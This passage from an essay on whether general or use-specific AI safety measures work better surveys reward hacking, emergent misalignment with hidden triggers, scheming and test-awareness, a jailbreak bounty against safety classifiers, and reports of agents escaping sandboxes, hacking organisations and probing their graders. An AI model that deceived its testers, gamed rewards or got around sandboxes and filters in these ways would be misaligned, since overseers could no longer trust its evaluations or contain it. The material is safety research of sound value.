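5. An authority certifies the system for that use. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design in this way, and they have no certificate for vehicles in general.
6. The hospital monitors the system and repeats the relevant steps after any change, such as a new camera or a new version of the program.

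Engineers can't decide by themselves how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West recount that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared to the risks of routine living. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and leave the decision to others.

Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, explains that engineers also try to eliminate a hazard first, then to make it rarer, and only then to limit the damage. For example, a nurse can connect a feeding tube to the wrong line if all the connectors fit each other. Training makes the mistake rarer, but connectors of different shapes make it impossible. Designers can use this solution because they know which tubes a hospital has.

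### Why a general-purpose model breaks the first step

In a 2014 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rob Bensinger argued that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't write a complete list of requirements or build a test environment that resembles every setting where the system will be used, because the more general a system is, the more reason its users have to try it in new settings.

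The later steps all depend on the first, because engineers can't list or test for the hazards of a use they have never heard of. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) likewise says that safety engineers can hardly foresee the relevant conditions for an autonomous machine if nobody knows or restricts its operating context. Restrictions in a developer's terms of use narrow the engineers' task only if something enforces them. Omohundro's staged approach would make the first step possible again by keeping early systems limited, but only for as long as the limits held.

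Testing also relies on a product behaving the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Brakes do, but a capable AI can model the people who inspect it. If passing an inspection serves its goals, it may act in ways that make it look safer than it is. Bensinger calls this deception, without implying that the AI has human motives. Its planning favors actions that mislead its programmers because those actions help achieve its goals. He warns that engineers who think only in terms of ordinary software faults could overlook such deception.

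Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and a test catches 90 percent of flawed models while passing all the sound ones. A model that passes then has a 1.1 percent chance of being flawed. But if the flaw makes a model behave well whenever someone tests it, the test catches nothing and the chance remains 10 percent. Repeating the test for each of fifty uses would not lower that chance, so the problem would affect every use.

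Bensinger was writing about machines that did not exist. Part of his prediction has since come true, even though there is no agreement that AGI has arrived. People now use the same models to write code, answer medical questions and rank military targets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also did something close to what he feared when they searched Hugging Face for clues about the program that would score them.

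Bensinger gives good reasons to expect gaps between specific safety measures, but his case for general measures is weaker. He wants AI systems to have goals that are safe in any situation, since nobody can predict which situations will arise, but he shows how hard such goals are to write down. A programmer might translate "don't deceive" as "don't communicate information you believe to be false", which permits lies of omission and misleading statements that are literally true. Bensinger suggests that systems could learn what their users want, and that researchers could develop better tools for verifying complex programs. These were still research topics in 2014, so he could not show that a general measure would close the gaps between specific ones.

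### The systems-safety objection

Many safety engineers think it is a mistake to look for safety in the model. Leveson gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall. Firing it away from oneself in the desert is safe, but firing it in the mall is extremely dangerous. In an earlier book, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014), she writes, "Safety is a system property, not a component property". The system includes the people, procedures and other machines around the component. On this view, one can't judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

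Khlaaf applies this reasoning to alignment, which she counts as a requirement, the engineering term for a statement of what a system should do. Safety concerns the harm that a system can cause even when it meets its requirements. A delivery robot may take the fastest route, as its owner wants, and still need a separate rule about pedestrians. By the same logic, a hospital that knew a model was aligned in general would still not know how many cancers the model would miss, so nobody could accredit the model for detecting cancer on that basis. Khlaaf thinks that the lack of a stated use has made general-purpose models "intractable" to evaluate. She recommends assessing each intended use separately instead of first trying to cover every conceivable task.

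Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron". He argues that people confuse safety with reliability. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Facial recognition can be highly accurate and still do great harm if a government uses it to persecute people. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe prefers simpler models that engineers can analyse. He was responding to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which focused on technical remedies but also recommended considering all the parts of an AI system and the context in which it operates.

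A former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the military, wants the Pentagon to adopt this approach. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, the officer asks for "fit-for-purpose" evaluation. Testers would measure a model's accuracy under the conditions of a particular mission and accredit it for that mission only, instead of declaring it "safe for government". A general model could organise the workflow, while specialised tools that had passed their own tests carried out the tasks. The officer thinks the Pentagon's existing rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, already sets the right standard.

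The objection is even stronger for misuse, because a model often lacks the context to identify a harmful request. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing emails, which lure people to malicious web pages. The email may look like any message about an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the page. Making the model refuse all phishing emails would require making it refuse all emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses work better because they operate where the attack arrives.

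The military record supports much of this. Officials have said that the fault in the Minab school strike lay outside any AI model. When Claude refused to answer researchers at one government agency, it was applying a safety measure that did not fit the setting.

But the objection is strongest where someone is responsible for how a model is used. A hospital can assess its own use of a model, but nobody does this for a person at home who thinks of a new use. Khlaaf and Dobbe could reply that developers should not release such models without stated limits. That policy would be consistent, but developers have already released the models to the public.

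Some hazards are also present in every setting where a model is used. Narayanan and Kapoor make their claim mainly about misuse and allow exceptions even there, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting around it. Measures against deception belong at least partly in the model, because a hospital can list deception as a hazard but cannot retrain the model.

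Leveson blames "uncoordinated, piecemeal" efforts for the slow progress of safety in healthcare, and wants designers to consider how all the parts work together. The systems approach therefore does not support fifty separate filters either.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Bensinger's concern is how many uses a measure covers, while Leveson's is whether it sits in one component or in the whole system. Those questions are separate, as these examples show:

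| | Inside the model | Around the model |
|---|---|---|
| One use or hazard | Training it to refuse questions about nerve agents | Having a doctor check every skin-cancer result |
| Many uses | Training it to be honest on every subject | Monitoring every action an agent takes, whatever its task |

Monitoring all of an agent's actions is a general safety measure, but it does not depend on the model being aligned. Someone who accepts all of Leveson's claims about systems could still prefer this monitoring to fifty separate checks.

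### Fifty safeguards or one

A general measure may not be the better choice, even if one is possible. Suppose a model has fifty uses, each with its own safeguard that has a 2 percent chance of failing. On average, one of the fifty safeguards will fail, and if the failures are independent, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

Now suppose that one general safeguard protects all fifty uses and fails with probability 10 percent. A failure somewhere is much less likely than before, but it would affect all fifty uses, so the average number of failures is 0.10 × 50, or five. The last column of the table shows the results if the developer installs both kinds of safeguard, assuming that they fail independently and that a use loses its protection only when both fail.

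| | Fifty separate safeguards | One general safeguard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that any use loses protection | 64% | 10% | 6.4% |
| Average number of unprotected uses | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Probability that five or more lose protection | 0.3% | 10% | 0.03% |
| Probability that all fifty lose protection | Practically zero | 10% | Practically zero |

Whether the general safeguard is better than the separate ones depends on the worst outcome. If someone could obtain instructions for a contagious virus through any of the uses, one unprotected use may be as bad as fifty. The general safeguard is then better, because the probability of any failure is 10 percent with it and 64 percent with the separate ones.

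The fifty uses could instead be in hospitals, banks and power companies. Society can cope with a failure in one, because the others still work and can help. Simultaneous failures would be far worse, but separate safeguards make them almost impossible.

Risk analysts distinguish between individual risk, the yearly probability that a given person dies, and societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this distinction to Starr. In the example, somebody who depends on a single use is safer with the separate safeguard, which fails 2 percent of the time, than with the general one, which fails 10 percent of the time. Society is also safer with separate safeguards if a disaster requires many uses to fail together. The general safeguard is better only when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Many of the fears about frontier models concern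 such disasters, but most everyday harms are not of this kind.

A general safeguard would make a failure somewhere less likely than domain-specific safeguards would if its failure probability were below 64 percent. Below 2 percent, it would also cause fewer failures on average, though all fifty uses would still lose protection together.

The assumption that safeguards fail independently favours the separate ones. Fifty filters built by the same team on the same model may share a weakness, and one trick might get past them all. If there is a 1 percent chance that a shared weakness disables every filter, the average number of failures rises from 1 to about 1.5. If that chance is above roughly 8 percent, the average exceeds five, and the separate safeguards lose their advantage on that measure as well. Experiments on AI models can show how often safeguards share weaknesses, which cannot be determined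 by calculation.

### What competition changes

The example holds the number of uses at fifty, but in a race the number grows. If customers find ten new uses a month and engineers build six safeguards a month, 48 uses are unprotected after a year. MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024), from a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, describes a similar imbalance in funding, with investment in assurance trailing the large investments that speed up AI.

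Engineers also have to reassess each use when the model changes. Suppose four teams each need two weeks to assess one use. If the developer replaces its model every 13 weeks, they can assess 26 of the fifty uses before they have to start again. If a rival's launch leads the developer to shorten that interval to eight weeks, they can assess only 16. Engineers would have to reassess a general safeguard too, but that work would not grow in proportion to the number of uses.

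Competition makes general measures more valuable, but it may also make developers less willing to adopt them. Dobbe describes what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility, in which engineers tend to deal with a software fault by adding another layer because no physical limits stop them. He thinks competitive or financial pressure often makes them choose such a patch over finding the cause and redesigning the system.

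Companies have a further reason to choose a domain-specific patch. A company that makes its own product ready for sale keeps most of the benefit, but one that discovers how to make models honest may find that rivals copy the method. A method that anyone can copy freely is what economists call a public good, something people can benefit from without paying and without leaving less for others. Companies tend to underinvest in public goods.

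In a hypothetical example with five developers, a patch costs one of them 1 and allows an earlier release worth 3, for a profit of 2. A general research project costs 10 and would be worth 4 to each developer, or 20 in total. A developer that funded the project alone would lose 6, so it chooses the patch. If all five shared the cost, each would pay 2 for a benefit worth 4. The research would also take longer than the patch and might fail, which makes it even less attractive to a company with a launch next month.

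The company could capture more of the benefit by keeping the measure secret, but its rivals' models would then lack it. Joint research, which Askell and colleagues recommend for other reasons too, would solve the problem better, as would a common rule requiring every developer to contribute.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much competition has reduced research. Developers also have some incentives to work on general measures. Frontier developers publish some of their safety research, which can attract staff and improve their reputations. Some general measures also improve the product, since customers prefer a model that doesn't invent facts. The public-good problem is probably worst for measures that customers never notice, such as protection against a model that deceives its testers.

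Competition can also affect what developers choose to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer who finds a dangerous answer can usually train the model to stop giving it, and so avoid bad publicity. But if the developer builds a complete hacking operation around the model and finds that the operation works, it may have no way to prevent this misuse, and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. This gives developers a reason not to run such tests, so Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead them, though they warn that outsiders can also be biased.

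### When one kind can replace the other

A domain-specific measure can be enough if something outside the model enforces limits on how it is used. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives two ways to use AI without an extensive safety assessment: give it only tasks that don't affect safety, or have a separate system take full responsibility for safety. An AI can control a boiler if a mechanical valve releases the pressure whatever the AI does. The engineers then don't need to know whether the model is honest, but the AI must not be able to interfere with the valve. OpenAI relied on sandboxes to contain its agents, and the agents escaped.

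General measures can replace specific ones when a hazard is the same everywhere and a model can recognise it without knowing the setting, as with sexual images of children. Phishing emails meet neither condition, because the harm depends on a web page that the model has not seen. For hazards like this, strengthening a general refusal mostly means refusing more innocent customers.

A general-purpose model used in high-stakes work needs both general and domain-specific safety measures. A hospital that uses one to detect cancer has to run its own tests, because even an honest model could miss too many cancers and the developer doesn't know the hospital's patients, cameras or procedures. But the hospital can't trust the results of those tests without a general measure against deception. The developer has to provide that measure, since the hospital sees only how the model behaves in one use.

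## Whether safety measures made for one setting carry over to others

A hospital that relies on a developer's general measure against deception needs that measure to work on the hospital's own tasks, which the developer has never seen. Researchers can test whether a measure carries over by training a model in one setting and observing it in another.

### Safety training that worked in chat but not in agents

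*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more realistic tests. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's real training. Some of these tasks let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. As expected, it learned to do this, which researchers call reward hacking. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage while working as a coding agent.

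The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewarded good answers to chat-style prompts. Misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent remained on tests where the model worked as an agent, according to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional misalignment*. If the model had sabotaged 20 of 100 agent tasks before the safety training, it could still have sabotaged as many as 14 afterwards.

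This supports the claim that a measure made for one use can leave another unprotected. But the 70 percent is the worst result among several tests, and the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn. More varied safety training was also effective against the problem. The gap therefore came from a narrow set of training prompts, which developers can widen if they know which uses to include.

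Tests can be too narrow in the same way. After its models broke into three organisations in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. These should detect a recurrence, but the company still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

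### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to behave badly in one setting can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small set of examples) to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

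The flawed code did not have this effect by itself. In a control experiment, models trained on the same code behaved normally in the standard tests when the users in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues think this is because secretly giving someone unsafe code suggests that whoever wrote the answer is malicious, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

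*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe the effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) as broad but uneven across test questions. In GPT-4o, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20 to 65 percent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

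A developer therefore can't judge a fix, or any other new training, only by the behaviour it targets. Training a model for one customer's task could change how it behaves with everyone else. Narrow training in good behaviour might also have broad effects, but these experiments did not test that.

### Repairs that hide the fault

Dubiński and colleagues, including Betley, tested whether common fixes remove this kind of misalignment or only confine it to certain situations. They first diluted the bad examples by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would want if it could have one wish, 100 times each. They also repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, which made the prompt look slightly more like the insecure code.

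| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The misaligned answers included harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to code, so the model was still broadly misaligned but showed it only when the format triggered it.

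A trigger can look ordinary. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Testers could easily miss this. Suppose one request in a hundred contains the trigger and the model answers a quarter of those badly. A service with a million requests a day would give 2,500 bad answers daily. A standard test of 800 answers would find none if its questions never contained the trigger. Testers who sampled real requests instead would need about 1,200 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

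Retraining the model on good conversations after the bad training worked much better than dilution and removed nearly all of the fault. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41 percent of the time to the Python prompts, which were the most likely to bring the fault back.

Anthropic uses a third repair, inoculation prompting, in training its own models. Developers add a line to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, for example by saying that cheating is allowed on this task. The model may still learn to cheat, but it is less likely to start misbehaving in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this cut the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Dubiński and colleagues found that the added line could later trigger misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 with such a line to give false answers to trivia questions, then repeated the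 line when they asked it the eight open questions. The model gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time if it had been trained on its own outputs, and 21.6 percent if it had been trained on another model's.

These experiments show that finding no problems on standard questions is weak evidence that a repair has worked everywhere. They are small and did not use reinforcement learning, so they don't show that Anthropic's products have such triggers.

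### Training that reached new tasks

Some safety training does carry over. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which an agent earns more by breaking a stated rule, for instance by using an outside service more often than the user allowed. In one form of training, the agent earned a reward for its work alone. In the other, the computer subtracted a fixed penalty, λ, whenever its records showed a violation. If V<sub>c</sub> is the highest reward available within the rules and V<sub>s</sub> the highest available by breaking them, obeying pays best when

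λ > V<sub>s</sub> − V<sub>c</sub>.

If the best honest result earns 0.7 and the best dishonest one 1.0, any penalty above 0.3 is enough to make the honest result score higher. Shen used a penalty of 1 and a small model with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the largest models have. On the task with the outside service, the untrained model finished the job without a violation in 72.9 percent of attempts. Training for reward alone lowered this to 25.0 percent, and training with the penalty raised it to 91.7 percent.

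Shen then gave both trained models office workflows they had never practised, in which the owner changed the rules for evidence and approval partway through. The model with safety training completed 89.1 percent of these safely, compared with 53.1 percent for the other. When the tasks combined changing rules with limits on outside services, its advantage shrank to 10.9 percentage points. In a third set of tasks, where an approval message itself created new duties, safety training raised the success rate from 27.1 to 62.5 percent.

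The training therefore taught the model something more general than a limit on one service. But Shen built all these tasks by similar methods, stated the rules in the instructions and used only violations that software could detect. Training for reward alone had also made the comparison model worse on the original tasks, so part of the advantage may come from the penalty preventing that damage.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train out scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written set of principles before it acts. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

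To see whether the training carried over, the researchers used 26 tests with more than 180 environments that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. This result is among the strongest evidence that a general safety measure can work.

However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that somebody might be testing it. The researchers found that a model acted covertly less often when it was aware of a test than when it was not, so they could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. Suppose that the trained model never acts covertly when it recognises a test and does so 2 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises four tests in five, testers will measure a rate of 0.4 percent, but the rate in real use will be 2 percent. In this hypothetical case, the training would still have helped,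 but by less than the tests suggested.

Bensinger had warned of this weakness in testing. The study also did not cover the hardest case he described, in which a model already has hidden goals and behaves well during training to keep them.

### Ten fixes by automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a much broader test of whether fixes carry over. Teams of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, did the research. They worked on ten failures separately, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The agents proposed a way to train a small model, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

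Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n results, so the agents could not succeed by solving one test and ignoring the others. A method that closes 40 percent of the gap on each of three tests scores 40 percent, while one that closes 60 percent on two and none on the third scores zero, even though its ordinary average is also 40 percent.

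Chen and colleagues also kept one test per failure hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden tests, the leading method did better than the untrained model. Some of the tests were more demanding than others:

| Failure | What the agents could improve on | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | Text-adventure games and other tests | More games from the same collection |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | A different kind of attack |
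| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Ordinary text tasks | An agent that uses tools |

The last row resembles the move from chat to agents, where Anthropic's ordinary safety training failed, but here the fix still worked. The selected methods also reduced nearly all the failures in conversations that another AI improvised, and they worked when used to train models up to 4.7 times larger.

When the agents could improve on only one test, the result did not generalise. This fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that varied safety training helps. A fix seems to carry over when developers train or select it against several versions of a problem.

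Those results show that a fix for deception reduces deception elsewhere, but not that it makes a model safer in other respects. Chen and colleagues warn that repairing one failure can worsen another, so they gave Claude Sonnet 5 the harder job of repairing all ten failures together in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, without making any of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours, its best method scored 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The method needed only about 2,400 training examples, but the same kind of audit that produced the score had also guided the search.

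The fixes made the models worse at following detailed instructions in the ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. The researchers' check rejected only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse in ability but not a noticeable loss. They did not test whether the fixes still work after long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where reward hacking tends to appear.

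If such fixes last, they could weaken the proposed link between racing and domain-specific measures, which depends on general research being slow. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their ideas, unlike the humans, and were credited with the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents usually beat the best human idea within a working day, and each cost about $4 an hour. At that speed, even a hurried developer could have time to look for a broader fix, if existing tests can measure the failure.

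### A filter for one subject

Anthropic has also had considerable success with a measure that covers only one kind of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are classifiers, which are programs that sort their input into categories. They read the user's request and the model's answer as it appears, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. Engineers write a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, which might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model turns the list into examples, and the engineers train the classifiers on them.

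Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for success. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Some extracted part of the information, but no one found a single method that made the model answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. This version also refused too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version that guarded only against questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model with these classifiers refused more than 95 percent of attempts to get around its safety training, compared with 14 percent without them. The classifiers raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

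*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the measure that uses 3.5 percent as much computing power as the researchers' copy of the older one. A simple detector checks the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computing power because the model has already computed it. The detector passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier for further checking. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged one request in 2,000.

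It is less certain that the new version is also harder to defeat. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. At the older rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the prizes and questions between some rounds. The evidence for lower cost is therefore stronger than the evidence for better protection, and both come from Anthropic, which sells the models.

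These filters do nothing about an agent that breaks into another company's servers. But engineers can use the same method for another subject by writing a new constitution and training new classifiers, which makes a collection of specific measures more practical. In the earlier example of fifty uses, fifty filters that each refused a different 0.38 percent of requests would together refuse 19 percent. At 0.05 percent each, they would refuse 2.5 percent.

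OpenAI also relies partly on filters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute switched off the filters that block hacking by GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes carried out simulated attacks outside the scope of its task.

### Taxis on mapped streets

Driverless taxis have one of the longest public safety records of any AI system limited to one use. Their operators keep them to areas they have mapped and conditions they have prepared for. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the operator Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85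 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, and 92 percent fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. The 2018 Uber crash showed that keeping to a small area is not enough without other precautions, but Waymo's figures suggest that combining the two can work very well.

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) is much more critical. Cummings sorted crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 by cause. In half of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, compared with about 30 percent for human drivers. The self-driving cars may have braked for obstacles that weren't there. Another 33 percent of the self-driving cars' crashes followed unexpected actions by other people, 10 percent involved something the car had failed to detect, and 7 percent came from bad planning.

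These are shares of all crashes, so they don't show how often the cars crash per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. If driverless cars are also hit from behind 30 times over the same distance but have only 30 other crashes, the share hit from behind rises to 50 percent, even though they have 40 percent fewer crashes. Cummings's figures are therefore compatible with Waymo's.

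Her other evidence more strongly challenges the idea that engineers can make a system safe by restricting its use. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the two rarest crash categories, and the two that made up 83 percent of crashes emerged once the cars were on real roads. Waymo later had to recall all its cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States, and school buses are an ordinary part of city traffic. Even for one use in a mapped area, the list of hazards was incomplete, and companies filled the gaps partly by learning from crashes.

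Cummings also rejects claims that AI drives better than people, because staff at every company help the cars remotely when they get into difficulty. Waymo's figures measure the whole service, including its maps and remote staff. That is the right comparison for a passenger or a pedestrian, and it fits Leveson's view that safety is a property of a whole system. But the record would not automatically carry over to the same software without that support. Cummings thinks weapons are such a case, because they move too fast for a person to supervise them properly.

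### What researchers have compared directly

Most of these studies compare using a safety measure with not using it, or with using a narrower version of it. None compares a general measure with a set of specific ones that requires the same resources.

Chen and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of separate and joint fixes, since they produced both for the same ten failures. But they made the separate fixes in small models and the joint ones in much larger models, with different tests and time limits, so the scores are not comparable. A fair comparison would start with two copies of one model. Agents would train ten separate fixes into the first copy, one after another, for half an hour each, and a single joint fix into the second for five hours. Researchers would then test both copies for all ten failures, since a later fix might have undone an earlier one. They would also test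 for an eleventh failure that neither group of agents had known about, because a general measure is supposed to protect against problems nobody has listed.
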